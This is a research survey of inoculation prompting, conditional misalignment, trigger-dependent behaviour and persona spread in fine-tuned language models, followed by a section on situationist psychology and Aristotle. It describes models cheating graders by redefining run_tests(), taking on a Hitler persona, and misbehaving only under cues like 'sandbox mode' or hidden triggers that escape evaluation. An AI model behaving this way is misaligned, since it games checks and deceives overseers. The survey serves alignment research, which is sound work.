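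Another group found inoculation prompting useful in RL without written reasoning. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 120-billion-parameter model for dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice. Without an inoculation prompt, the model gave misaligned answers nearly all the time, on those subjects and on others. Inoculation prompting usually kept this behavior from becoming the default, but in at least one training run the misalignment spread anyway.

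### Good behaviour until a cue appears

In the toy model, an inoculated agent still bluffs 98.2% of the time when it is given its training prompt again. The main objection to inoculation prompting is that it may likewise leave real models conditionally misaligned instead of removing the misalignment. The problem is worse if text other than the training prompt can also trigger the behavior.

The original study of emergent misalignment contained an early, unrecognised example of inoculation prompting, in models that seemed unharmed by training on insecure code requested for teaching. Tan and colleagues suspected that the teaching purpose was protecting the models in this way, though another explanation was that giving bad code to a teacher isn't malicious. Tan and colleagues then gave the trained models the system prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", and a small fraction of the answers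 to general questions became misaligned. The original model showed no such effect.

Dubiński and colleagues tested this more thoroughly, with seven GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching data. Without a cue, the models gave almost no misaligned answers. When the researchers put each question inside a message about preparing class materials, with a note that the answer was for legitimate purposes and contained no intentional errors, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers under the same wording. The effect was weaker in GPT-4o models trained on the teaching data, where only 0.3% of answers were misaligned.

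Ordinary inoculation prompts left similar weaknesses. Tan and colleagues had already found that models trained on insecure code under the "malicious, evil" prompt became misaligned again when told that they were evil, unsurprisingly given the content of that prompt. But "You write insecure code" and "You write secure code" also caused some misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment under prompts unrelated to code, such as an instruction to be as truth-seeking as possible. Rates were especially high when the prompt encouraged politically incorrect answers. These prompts did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on models trained on secure code.

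Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation on a role. They used a dataset with 90 answers that matched facts about Adolf Hitler, such as a liking for Wagner, among about 3,000 harmless examples. All 90 questions asked for an unusual answer format. Without inoculation, a model trained on these data gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers when a question asked for that format. They then trained ten models with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Inoculation failed in one. Of the other nine, four never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, and three did so in at most 1% of answers.

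When the inoculation prompt was restored, the nine models claimed to be Hitler nearly every time, far more often than the model without inoculation. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought the role back in up to 90% of one model's answers and in none of another's. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could bring it back. These prompts share words with the inoculation prompt but not its meaning, as the owl-hating prompt shared a word with the owl-loving one. The toy model doesn't capture this because its prompt is either present or absent. In a real model, training may attach the role to particular words or to the form of a sentence.

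A different inoculation prompt, which told the model to answer personal questions as a well-known twentieth-century person might, worked much better. The Hitler role disappeared in every run without a system prompt, and only prompts very close to the original brought it back. Dubiński and colleagues treat the two results as examples of what can happen, not as an estimate of what usually happens. A developer who tests one prompt successfully therefore learns little about whether another will work.

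### Mixing in good examples and training on them later

Dubiński and colleagues also found conditional misalignment after two remedies more familiar than inoculation: mixing good examples into the training data and adding a round of good training at the end. The system prompt with the code-like template again triggered it.

| Training | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
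|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | At most about 2% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat | At most about 2% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 ordinary chats | Near zero | 0.41% |

Ordinary chat needed to make up only a tenth of the data for GPT-4o to show almost no bad behavior without the cue. A developer could mistake this for proof that the bad data had done no harm.

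The cue can be a topic as well as a format. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions or to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. When asked how to make quick money in the maritime industry, it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. Similarly, if the firm's bluffing transcripts were all about machinery, the agent might be honest in ordinary chats but bluff when someone mentioned a tractor.

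Later training worked much better against the code template than mixing did. The remaining rate of 0.41% is above the original model's 0% but far below 25%, and most of it came from two of the eight test questions. The template may not have been the strongest cue, so the remaining risk could be higher, but this is still the least worrying of the results. It contrasts with the 70% that remained in Anthropic's agent tests. The two studies differ in their models, data and tests, so it's hard to tell which difference matters.

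All of these treatments lowered misalignment when the prompt contained no cue, and Dubiński and colleagues still consider them potentially useful. But a developer could wrongly trust a clean test result. Someone who knows about the fish recipes can ask about fishing, but a developer with millions of training examples from many suppliers may not know which subjects to test.

### Do the model's own answers help?

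Much of the evidence for conditional misalignment comes from training a model on text it didn't write. In production RL, the model instead learns from answers it has just produced under the inoculation prompt. Those answers should already be fairly probable, so training should have less to change.

Dubiński and colleagues tested this with supervised fine-tuning on false answers to trivia questions. The inoculation prompt told the model to get trivia obviously wrong and to handle everything else truthfully and helpfully. The researchers trained one GPT-4.1 model on false answers written by GPT-4.1 and another on false answers written by Qwen3-32B. They removed every answer containing a word that began with "a" so that the models would still have something to learn that the prompt didn't ask for.

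Both models then received general questions under the exact inoculation prompt. The model trained on Qwen's answers was misaligned 21.6% of the time, and the model trained on GPT-4.1's own answers 11.6%. These misaligned answers went against the prompt, which asked for helpful answers to anything other than trivia. Under two variants of the prompt, one harmless and one that asked for right answers, the model trained on its own answers showed no misalignment. The result under the variants may matter more in practice, since a developer who avoids reusing the exact prompt will still encounter prompts that resemble it.

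The benefit depended on the model. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially, but it didn't help Qwen3-32B.

Training on written reasoning may also help. When DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on false answers that Qwen wrote without reasoning, 18.4% of its answers under the inoculation prompt were misaligned. When Dubiński and colleagues had Qwen reason before answering and trained on both the reasoning and the answers, the rate fell to 3.1%. They suggest that reasoning such as "the user wants a wrong answer" gives the model a harmless explanation for each lie. But training on the same answers with the reasoning removed also lowered the rate, to 6.3%, so most of the improvement came from something other than the reasoning text, perhaps the answers themselves or the empty reasoning markers that remained.

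These results may help explain why inoculation worked so well at Anthropic, where the models reasoned and wrote their own answers. Another Anthropic experiment also supports this explanation. When researchers rewrote finished episodes to include a prompt permitting hacks and used them for supervised fine-tuning, the models still became misaligned, especially in agent tests. Reward hacking may also be easier to inoculate against than a Nazi persona, because a model's earlier training associates hacking less strongly with malice.

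This evidence doesn't rule out conditional misalignment in Anthropic's inoculated models. The 75% to 90% reduction was measured without the inoculation prompt, and such tests can easily miss misalignment that appears only under certain prompts. Dubiński and colleagues did no RL, so their results don't settle the question either. The obvious next experiment is to test RL-trained models with the inoculation prompt, its opposite and a range of similar prompts.

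### Adapters that leave with the bad behaviour

If a prompt can become a cue for bad behaviour, one alternative is to bring out that behaviour during training with something users can't type. Riché and colleagues do this with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that a developer can attach to a model or remove. They train one adapter on the unwanted trait alone, then freeze it and leave it attached while they train a second adapter on the real data. They then remove the first adapter, so the finished model has only the second.

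In the toy model, suppose the frozen adapter adds 6 to the log-odds of a bluff in every context, and the firm trains under an ordinary assistant prompt. Training must then raise the log-odds from +2 to +4. Because no special prompt marks the examples, the whole change goes to b, which rises from −4 to −2. With the adapter removed, the model bluffs 11.9% of the time by default. An equally strong inoculation prompt gives a lower default rate, 4.7%, but leaves a c that a later prompt can activate. If the adapter added 8, b would not change.

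Riché and colleagues compared the method with inoculation prompting and other alternatives in nine tests on five families of models. In one test, the data was reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French, and the goal was for the model to learn French without becoming misaligned. The basic adapter reduced misalignment more than inoculation prompting did, and the model used about the same amount of French. Averaged over all nine tests, the adapter kept out the unwanted trait well but also kept out more of the wanted one. These averages are very uncertain, so the size of any advantage isn't clear.

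The clearest gain was that fewer unexpected cues triggered misbehavior. In three tests, Riché and colleagues tried system prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its sentence structure, reused its key words or mentioned the subject of the training data. Models trained with inoculation prompting misbehaved under such prompts, while the basic adapter added no new cues. An automated search for harmful conversations didn't find any either, although they call this weak evidence. Two versions that also learned when to weaken the adapter preserved more of the wanted trait but brought back some of the cues.

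Adapters can also work when no prompt elicits the behaviour before training. For example, a safety-trained model may refuse an instruction to produce hate speech, which makes that instruction a poor inoculation prompt. Riché and colleagues could still train hate speech into an adapter and use the adapter to keep hate speech out of the finished model. A developer might hesitate to build such an adapter because it can be used to produce hate speech.

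### A new word for bad behaviour

O'Brien and colleagues kept the prompt but gave it a cue that would never occur by accident. They added a new token, a unit of text the model had never seen, to stand for a kind of quarantine. In midtraining, a stage between pre-training and post-training, they trained the model on documents about AI systems that misbehave in quarantine for the sake of safety research and behave well elsewhere. They then trained it on dangerous advice, with a system prompt placing it in quarantine, and tested it without the token.

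The midtrained model gave dangerous advice in 21% of answers to new questions of the same kind, compared with 49% for a model that had the same prompts but no midtraining. Average misalignment on six broader tests was 17% with midtraining and 41% without it. The midtrained model still learned harmless features of the data, such as answering in German. However, ordinary inoculation prompting was better at preventing dangerous advice and about as good on the broader tests, and it didn't require writing and training on hundreds of millions of tokens of documents.

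The results also varied with the model and the number of documents. The method didn't work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family, and on a 550-billion-parameter model it reduced broad misalignment but not dangerous advice. Adding documents helped only up to a point. With six times as many as in the best case, dangerous advice rose from 26% to 38%. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that after enough examples of misbehaving AI, the model learns the misbehaviour more readily than the condition attached to it.

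The new token didn't prevent unexpected cues either. O'Brien and colleagues replaced it with ordinary English words in an otherwise plain system prompt:

| System prompt during the test | Dangerous advice | Misalignment on broader tests |
|---|---|---|
| An AI assistant | 21% | 17% |
| An AI assistant in sandbox mode | 38% | 27% |
| An AI assistant in simulation mode | 43% | 33% |
| An AI assistant in quarantine mode | 51% | 37% |

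Before the training on dangerous advice, all four prompts gave the same rates, zero for dangerous advice and 2% on the broader tests. The model had learned to associate its bad behaviour with the general idea of a special test environment as well as with the token. A developer might well put "sandbox" or "simulation" in a real system prompt.

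## What else decides how far a fine-tuned role spreads?

A training prompt can limit where a behaviour appears even if it doesn't ask for that behaviour. When Zhao, Wu and colleagues trained a goblin habit into small models under role prompts that never mentioned goblins, the habit mostly appeared only under the training prompt for some of those roles. Their explanation, the persona hierarchy model, is that the default persona influences how a model behaves in every other role. Training under a prompt that evokes something close to the default persona changes that persona, so the behaviour spreads to other roles, while training under a prompt that evokes a very different character mostly changes that character.

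### Distance from the default persona

Zhao and colleagues tested this idea on 120 fine-tuned models. They used two base models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, and four behaviours: mentioning goblins, agreeing with a user's wrong arithmetic, writing code that passes only the visible tests, and keeping mathematical reasoning short. For each pairing of base model and behaviour, they trained 15 copies, each with a different system prompt. Some prompts described ordinary jobs, such as secretary or merchant. Others described an angel, an amnesiac or an artificial being made by alchemists, and one was a string of random characters.

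They measured each prompt's distance from the default before any of this training. The original model read 10,000 passages of web text under the prompt, and they averaged its activations at the last point before it would start to answer. They did the same with no system prompt. The distance is

d(s) = 1 − cos[ μ(s), μ(default) ]

where μ(s) is the average under prompt s, and cos is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. They calculated d at each of nine middle layers and took the mean.

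The further a prompt was from the default, the narrower the behaviour learned under it. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. The paper's abstract describes this as a correlation with similarity, but the analysis used distance. The squared correlations suggest that distance accounts for about half of the variation in narrowness in Qwen and a third in Llama. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend distance for ranking training prompts, not for predicting how often a behaviour will appear elsewhere.

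In the toy model, the prompt's distance from the default persona would determine how each training step is divided between b, which applies everywhere, and c, which needs the prompt. When the prompt is near the default, a large share goes to b. This is a problem for the firm with the bluffing negotiator, because Lu and colleagues found that ordinary professional roles are close to the default persona. Fine-tuning the model to bluff as a ghost might damage the firm's safety notices less than fine-tuning it to bluff as a salesman.

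The correlation could also arise because a prompt that is far from the default may be far from every other prompt too. Behaviour learned under a string of random characters could stay confined to that prompt because no other prompt resembles it, even if the default persona plays no special part.

It is also unclear how well the result applies to commercial systems, because both models are small and every context in the study is a fixed system prompt. A role can instead build up over a long conversation or come from a document, and in those cases it isn't obvious which text counts as the training context.

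### Where the learned behaviour sits

In the chat format these models use, the system prompt comes first, then the user's message, then a short marker that opens the assistant's reply. The marker is identical in every conversation, so a behaviour that depends on the model's activations there could appear under any prompt. A behaviour that depends on activations at the system prompt should disappear when that prompt is removed.

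Zhao and colleagues checked this with activation patching. While a fine-tuned model read its input, they replaced its activations at one layer, either around the system prompt or at the marker, with those of the original model reading the same text. If the learned behaviour became rarer, the replaced activations had been helping to produce it.

When the goblin habit was narrow, patching the system prompt reduced it a lot and patching the marker did little. In the model trained as a helpful assistant, where the habit was broad, patching the marker had the larger effect. The pattern was less clear for test-cheating code. The marker mattered in most of the models, but the system prompt again mattered more in the narrower ones.

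Patching had the most effect in the middle third of Qwen's layers. In a copy trained to cheat as a helpful assistant, patching the marker at one of these layers cut cheating from 72% to 46%. That is a large effect for one layer, but no single layer accounts for all of the behaviour.

### Moving a role closer to the default

A correlation can't show whether closeness to the default makes behaviour spread, so Zhao and colleagues tried to change that closeness. They first trained a behaviour with no system prompt, then trained under a role prompt.

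When all of a model's training to mention goblins used a role prompt, it mentioned them in 63.8% of answers with that prompt and 0.4% with other prompts. When the model was first trained to mention goblins with no system prompt, and then trained with the role prompt, the figures were 72.8% and 68.0%. Much of this spread came from the first stage, after which the model mentioned goblins in 46.4% of answers under the other prompts. But the second stage added 21.6 points, while the same training added almost nothing without the first stage.

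Training a model on one behaviour can make a different behaviour, taught later, spread further. When a model was first trained to mention goblins, the narrowness of later training in sycophancy, meaning agreement with wrong answers, fell from 20.7 points to 7.4. The goblin training had also moved the role prompts closer to the default. Companies usually train models in many stages, which may help explain why goblins spread far beyond ChatGPT's Nerdy prompt but stayed close to a similar prompt in this study.

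In the first stage of a second experiment, the model learned to reproduce, under a "playful mentor" prompt modelled on the Nerdy prompt, the answers it had given to 8,000 web texts under a different prompt. This stage taught no new habit. In the second stage, the model learned one of three behaviours as the playful mentor. The last row is a control in which both first-stage prompts were unrelated to the mentor.

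| Answers copied in the first stage | Distance from default | Narrowness, goblins | Narrowness, sycophancy | Narrowness, reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Control | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

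Copying the default brought the mentor closest to the default and made all three behaviours spread the most. For reward hacking, the training prompt no longer made any difference. These results are the best evidence that distance itself has an effect, because the first stage involved neither goblins nor cheating.

The size of the effect is harder to judge. Copying the default removed 94% of the distance, but goblins still appeared mostly under the mentor prompt. The control also lowered sycophancy's narrowness by 9 points while hardly changing the distance, so some of the drop from 26.0 to 5.6 may come from extra training of any kind.

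### Penalising changes under the default prompt

Zhao and colleagues also tested the remedy suggested earlier for the negotiator, a penalty on departures from the original model's answers when the role prompt is absent. They call it persona-preserving regularization, and the full loss is

L(θ) = −average of log p(y | r, x; θ) + average of KL[ p(· | x; θ₀) ‖ p(· | x; θ) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the role's transcripts, with the role prompt r in the context. In the second term, θ₀ is the original weights, and r is not in either model's context.

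In the toy model, the penalty separates cases that have the same ordinary loss:

| b | c | Bluffs with the prompt | Bluffs without the prompt | Ordinary loss | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 98.2% | 50.0% | 0.018 | 0.603 |
| −2 | 6 | 98.2% | 11.9% | 0.018 | 0.073 |
| −3 | 7 | 98.2% | 4.7% | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| −4 | 8 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.018 | 0 |

The total is lowest in the last row, so a strong enough penalty keeps b at −4, and the whole change must come from c. The firm gets its negotiator, and its safety notices stay as honest as before.

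The toy model assumes that b is the same under every prompt except the negotiator's. In a real model, protecting the answers given with no system prompt might not protect those given under a prompt for a mathematics tutor or an estate agent. Zhao and colleagues tested this by training under "You are a helpful assistant", the prompt from which behaviours spread most easily, and then measuring the behaviour under many other prompts.

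| Model and behaviour | Training prompt, no penalty | Other prompts, no penalty | Training prompt, with penalty | Other prompts, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, goblins | 56.0% | 39.4% | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen, reward hacking | 69.0% | 69.5% | 74.2% | 10.7% |
| Llama, goblins | 60.1% | 50.5% | 64.0% | 6.1% |
| Llama, reward hacking | 87.9% | 87.1% | 86.7% | 24.5% |

The penalty applied only when there was no system prompt, but the behaviour also became much rarer under characters that were never penalised, as expected if those characters share something with the default. But Llama still cheated in about a quarter of its answers under other prompts.

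A simpler version worked about as well. Zhao and colleagues collected answers that the original model gave without a system prompt and mixed them into the training data. The firm could do this without changing its training software.

The penalty's effect depends on where it is applied. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of penalty to the training examples themselves. It prevented emergent misalignment but also held back learning on harmless tasks that required new behaviour, such as an artificial form of arithmetic. A penalty on the negotiator's own transcripts would likewise make it harder for the model to learn the bluffing the firm wants. Applying the penalty without the negotiator prompt leaves the role free to change.

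Kaczér and colleagues got their best results by selecting which good examples to mix into the training data. They chose answers to which an aligned model assigned high probability but deliberately misaligned models assigned low probability, and left out refusals because these made the trained model less coherent. Randomly chosen examples gave weaker protection and led to more incoherent answers.

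Keeping the default clean can hide what the model has learned to do in other contexts. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama on 6,000 pieces of reckless financial advice, each with a trigger in the system prompt, such as a particular date or a meaningless code. Without the penalty, between 28% and 49% of answers to general questions were misaligned even when the trigger was absent, so a tester would have noticed the problem. The penalty cut this to between 2% and 5%, but about 60% or more of answers were still misaligned when the trigger was present. The method therefore produces conditional misalignment on purpose, which is acceptable if the developer knows the trigger and controls who can use it.

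### Why did inoculation do worse in this test?

In reinforcement learning, the penalty did more than confine the bad behaviour. *Steering RL Training* (2025) tested this by training Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a faulty grader. Each problem states that a function called run_tests() will check the solution. If the model's code includes its own run_tests(), the grader runs that instead, so an empty function earns full marks. Before training, the model tries this in about one answer in a thousand, but it usually learns the trick within 100 training steps.

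Zhao and colleagues trained the model under a prompt that cast it as an expert programmer, then tested it under the same prompt, a helpful-assistant prompt, a prompt forbidding reward hacking, and no system prompt. For inoculation, they trained under a prompt that explained the loophole and permitted its use. The accuracy figures below are averages over the four test conditions.

| Training | Reward hacking across the four prompts | Correct solutions |
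|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 39.5% |
| Ordinary RL | 41.8% to 54.7% | 44.0% |
| RL with a penalty under the training prompt | 0% | 40.3% |
| RL with inoculation | 23.3% to 45.1% | 39.1% |
| RL with a penalty under the default prompt | 0% to 0.2% | 44.2% |

After ordinary RL, the model cheated in 53.6% of its answers even when the prompt told it not to. Both penalties stopped this, but only the penalty applied under the default prompt kept the gain in accuracy. The result on cheating looks reliable, but the gain in accuracy was only about five percentage points and varied a lot between runs, with 150 test problems and three training runs per method.

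The toy model doesn't predict that cheating will also disappear under the training prompt, because the penalty doesn't stop c from growing. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how RL works. Supervised fine-tuning data already contain the bad behaviour, but in RL the model has to find the trick by chance before the grader can reward it, so a penalty that makes the trick rarer everywhere gives training fewer chances to reinforce it. When the penalty was weak, a prompt that described the loophole still produced some cheating (7.6% of answers at the lowest setting).

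This success may not depend on the default persona. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applied the penalty to the model's predictions of the words in the task prompt, but not to its answers. Reward hacking stayed under 3% on three tasks where ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%, and accuracy was as good or better. Perhaps it is enough to stop training from changing how the model represents a task, regardless of its persona.

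Inoculation did poorly in Zhao and colleagues' study but greatly reduced emergent misalignment in Anthropic's production study. The two studies measured different things. Zhao and colleagues tested for reward hacking itself. According to *Steering RL Training*, Anthropic tested whether the hacking led to wider misalignment, not whether the models had learned to hack in ordinary use. An inoculated model might cheat on code without turning hostile, just as Tan and colleagues' inoculated models still wrote insecure code.

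Chance also affects how far a role spreads. *Steering RL Training* reports that some inoculated runs ended with little cheating, while in others the model learned the trick almost completely. In Zhao and colleagues' runs, the rate with no system prompt averaged 23.3%, with a standard deviation of 17.4 points over three runs. A single run could have made inoculation look either very effective or useless.

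Model size may matter too. Kaczér and colleagues found that inoculation worked well in a model with 32 billion parameters but less well in one with 7 billion, and Zhao and colleagues' model has only 4 billion. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because a hint about a loophole worked almost perfectly in the two small Qwen models of the *Countdown-Code* study.

The wording of the prompt doesn't explain the difference either. Mallen, who co-wrote the inoculation study by Wichers and colleagues, noted that general prompts worked in Anthropic's RL, while supervised fine-tuning needed prompts that described the misbehaviour quite specifically. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, another supervised experiment, found only one prompt that eventually worked, which drew heavily on the prompt used to generate the training data. Zhao and colleagues combined a specific prompt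 with RL, which should have been the easier case, and still got only partial protection. The most important difference between their result and Anthropic's is the outcome each measured, so a fair comparison would measure both cheating and wider misalignment in the same models.

### Which layers the training changes

The choice of which layers to train also affects how far a behaviour spreads to other topics. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the last few layers, unsafe advice on other topics rose less steeply with unsafe advice on the trained topic, as measured on the probit scale. They didn't test what happens when a role is trained under one prompt and that prompt is then replaced.

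A less steep line doesn't always mean less spread. For unsafe medical advice carrying over to do-it-yourself projects, the slope is 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. This example gives both lines an invented intercept of −0.5.

| Unsafe answers on the trained topic | On the other topic, first layers trained | On the other topic, last layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62% | 49% |
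| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 10% | 10% | 17% |

With these numbers, training the last layers reduces spread only if the model gives unsafe advice more than half the time on the trained topic. The real lines have different intercepts, so the crossing point will vary. Mukherjee and colleagues likewise claim this benefit only for models that have learned the behaviour well.

Training only the last three layers gave a lower slope than training only the first three in 48 of 50 comparisons, each for one model and one pair of topics. Training only early layers could spread a behaviour more than training the whole model. For OLMo 3 7B, the slope from medical advice to extreme sports was 1.15 with only the first three layers trained, 0.82 with all layers trained and 0.69 with only the last three.

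The five models didn't always follow the same line. When models learned to give reckless sports advice, the slope for medical advice was between 0.39 and 0.66 in four of them but only 0.16 in OLMo. A developer would need to check a new model before relying on a line fitted to other models.

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, which spread whichever layers they trained, simply generalizes more easily than unsafe advice. Bluffing could resemble either behaviour.

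### Elicitation or distance?

There are now two accounts of which training prompts limit spread: those that already bring out the behaviour before training, as in inoculation, and those far from the default persona. These could be competing explanations or two descriptions of the same thing.

In the toy model they are separate. A prompt that elicits bluffing gives c a high starting value, so there is less left to learn. A prompt far from the default lowers the share of the learning that goes to b. The firm again trains until the agent bluffs 98.2% of the time with the prompt:

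| Starting value of c | Share of the change that goes to b | Bluffs without the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50.0% |
| 6 | 50% | 4.7% |
| 0 | 10% | 3.9% |
| 6 | 10% | 2.2% |

In some experiments, a prompt limited how far a behavior spread even though it didn't elicit that behavior. The goblin habit stayed tied to role prompts that had nothing to do with goblins, which fits the effect of fixed prompts that Riché and Warncke (2026) described in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. Wichers and colleagues used a worked example of reward hacking as one of their inoculation prompts. Oddly, it produced no hacking in the original Mixtral model but protected the model well during training.

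A prompt's distance from the default doesn't fully explain how far a role spreads. In Tan and colleagues' experiment with Spanish and capital letters, the prompt held back whichever habit it named and let the other spread. Each prompt has only one distance from the default, so distance can't explain why one habit spread more than the other under the same prompt. What the prompt asks for must matter as well.

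The persona hierarchy study doesn't fully separate the two accounts. Its 15 training prompts included one asking for brief reasoning, one asking for code that passes only the given test, and one telling the model to treat the user's answer as correct. Each is an inoculation prompt for one of the four behaviours. If these prompts were also far from the default, they would have strengthened the correlation with distance even if elicitation was the actual cause.

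Measurements of inoculated models suggest a way to combine the accounts. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models on five sets of harmful advice under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt. The researchers then tried many other prompts and, for each, compared the model's activations just before it answered to its average activations on the training examples.

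The closer a prompt brought the model's activations to those during training, the more misbehaviour returned. The rank correlation was 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for similarity between prompt texts. In a second test, where the suppressed habit was writing in capitals, activations predicted its return (0.90 and 0.92), but text similarity didn't predict it at all.

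Dubiński and colleagues found a clear case of this mismatch with the prompt that asked for answers a "well-known 20th-century person" might give. Deleting "well-known" barely changed the text, but the model no longer took on the Hitler role. Slight paraphrases with the same meaning did elicit the role.

On this view, training attaches a behaviour to the region of activation space in which the model learned it. The behaviour appears under any prompt that puts the model in or near that region. If the model's default state is nearby, the behaviour spreads to ordinary conversations. A prompt that elicits bluffing may work partly by moving the model to a region where bluffing is already normal. For a polite assistant, that region is probably some distance from the default.

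Kwon and colleagues measured activations after training, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. The model's resemblance to its training state may be a result of being about to misbehave rather than a cause of the misbehavior. They also chose the layer that gave the strongest correlation, an advantage the comparison of texts didn't have.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, avoided the first problem by measuring overlap before fine-tuning. They compared the activations of 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on harmful training questions and on unrelated test questions. The more a test question overlapped with the training questions, the more similarly fine-tuning changed the model's activations on both. Activations from before fine-tuning also predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how badly the model later answered each question. They compared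 questions rather than roles, but the firm could make the same kind of measurement on its negotiator prompt before training.

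## Does the contrast match situational pressure and habituation in people?

A salesman may bluff because the sale in front of him rewards it, or because years of selling have made him someone who bluffs. A prompt seems to act like the pressure of that one sale, changing behavior while it lasts, and fine-tuning like the years of practice that form character. If this comparison holds, research on people could help predict which roles will generalize in models.

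Writers on AI have already applied both ideas, situational pressure and habituation, to language models. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) draws on the psychology of situations to explain why morally irrelevant details can affect a model's moral judgements. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, describes the document that guides the character of Anthropic's Claude models as Aristotelian "to its core", because it emphasises cultivating good judgement over imposing rules.

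### The power of situations

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale that they were helping to study how punishment affects learning. An experimenter instructed them to give another man an electric shock for each wrong answer, increasing the voltage each time from 15 up to 450 volts. The other man was an actor and received no shocks. In the version Milgram published first, 26 of 40 men went to 450 volts, and none stopped before 300.

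Milgram then changed the situation. When two other supposed volunteers refused to go on, 4 of 40 participants continued to the end. When somebody else pressed the switch and the participant did a related task, 37 of 40 continued to the end. Milgram recruited similar people each time, so differences in character can't easily explain a range from 10% to over 90%.

John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973) used much gentler pressure. They asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and give a short talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students who had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 45% of those who were just on time and 10% of those who believed they were late.

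Some of the students were on their way to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help an injured stranger. Of these, 53% offered help, compared with 29% of those going to talk about jobs. This difference was not statistically significant, but with only 40 students, Darley and Batson could easily have missed a real effect.

In 1999, the philosopher Gilbert Harman used such experiments to argue that there is no evidence that people have character traits in the ordinary sense. When we see someone behave badly, we tend to blame a trait and overlook the situation, a mistake psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. According to *Indispensability of Character* (2001), Harman also implied that moral philosophy should focus on particular problems instead of good character.

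John Doris made a more limited claim in his 2002 book *Lack of Character*, which developed an argument from his article *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (1998). He accepted that people have stable local traits, such as honesty in examinations. But he doubted that many people have global traits, such as an honesty that holds across very different situations and comes with other virtues.

DePaul defends the idea of character by arguing that the experiments Harman cites turned out much as Plato would have predicted. Other defenders say that virtue is a skill that takes a long time to develop, so we should expect most people to lack it. Milgram's results also leave some room for character, because 14 of the 40 men in the first version of his experiment stopped before the end, under the same pressure as the 26 who continued.

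The Stanford prison experiment of 1971 is much weaker evidence, although people often cite it to show that a role can take over whoever plays it. The psychologist Philip Zimbardo assigned students to be guards in a mock prison, and they soon began to mistreat the "prisoners". Using archives and interviews with participants, Thibault Le Texier (2019) found that the researchers had told the guards how to treat the prisoners and had decided some of their conclusions in advance. Some of the guards' cruelty may therefore have come from following instructions, which would make it more like a prompted role than one that developed by itself.

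### How practice forms character

Aristotle gave the classic account of habituation in Book II of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. People become just by doing just acts, as they become builders by building, but a stone falls by nature and will not learn to rise even if thrown upwards ten thousand times. A model that people only prompt is like the stone in this respect, because it does not acquire habits from its conversations, however many it has.

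Aristotle thinks repetition is necessary for virtue but not sufficient. A person acts virtuously only if he knows what he is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from a firm and lasting disposition. Aristotle compares this with grammar, where a person can produce a correct sentence by chance or with another's help without knowing grammar himself.

Feelings matter too, since a person who gives up a pleasure is temperate if he does so gladly but not if he resents it. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), which applies this theory to language models, notes that a virtuous person and a merely continent one may do the same thing. The continent person wants to do otherwise and controls himself.

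In his 1980 essay *Aristotle on Learning to Be Good*, Myles Burnyeat reads Aristotle as saying that practice teaches a learner which acts are good, and that the learner can come to understand the reasons later. A child who shares his toys because his parents insist may discover that sharing is worthwhile and start to enjoy it. On this reading, habituation is a way of coming to understand something as well as a way of making an action automatic.

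Modern psychologists usually mean something simpler by "habit". Wendy Wood and David Neal (2007) describe habits as tendencies to repeat a past response when a person encounters a familiar cue, such as a place or a preceding action. The person can respond without a current goal and may no longer want the result.

Phillippa Lally and colleagues (2010) followed 96 volunteers who each chose a daily behaviour, such as drinking a glass of water after breakfast, and regularly rated how automatic it felt. The ratings rose quickly at first and then levelled off, along a curve of the form

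automaticity after t days = a − b e^(−ct)

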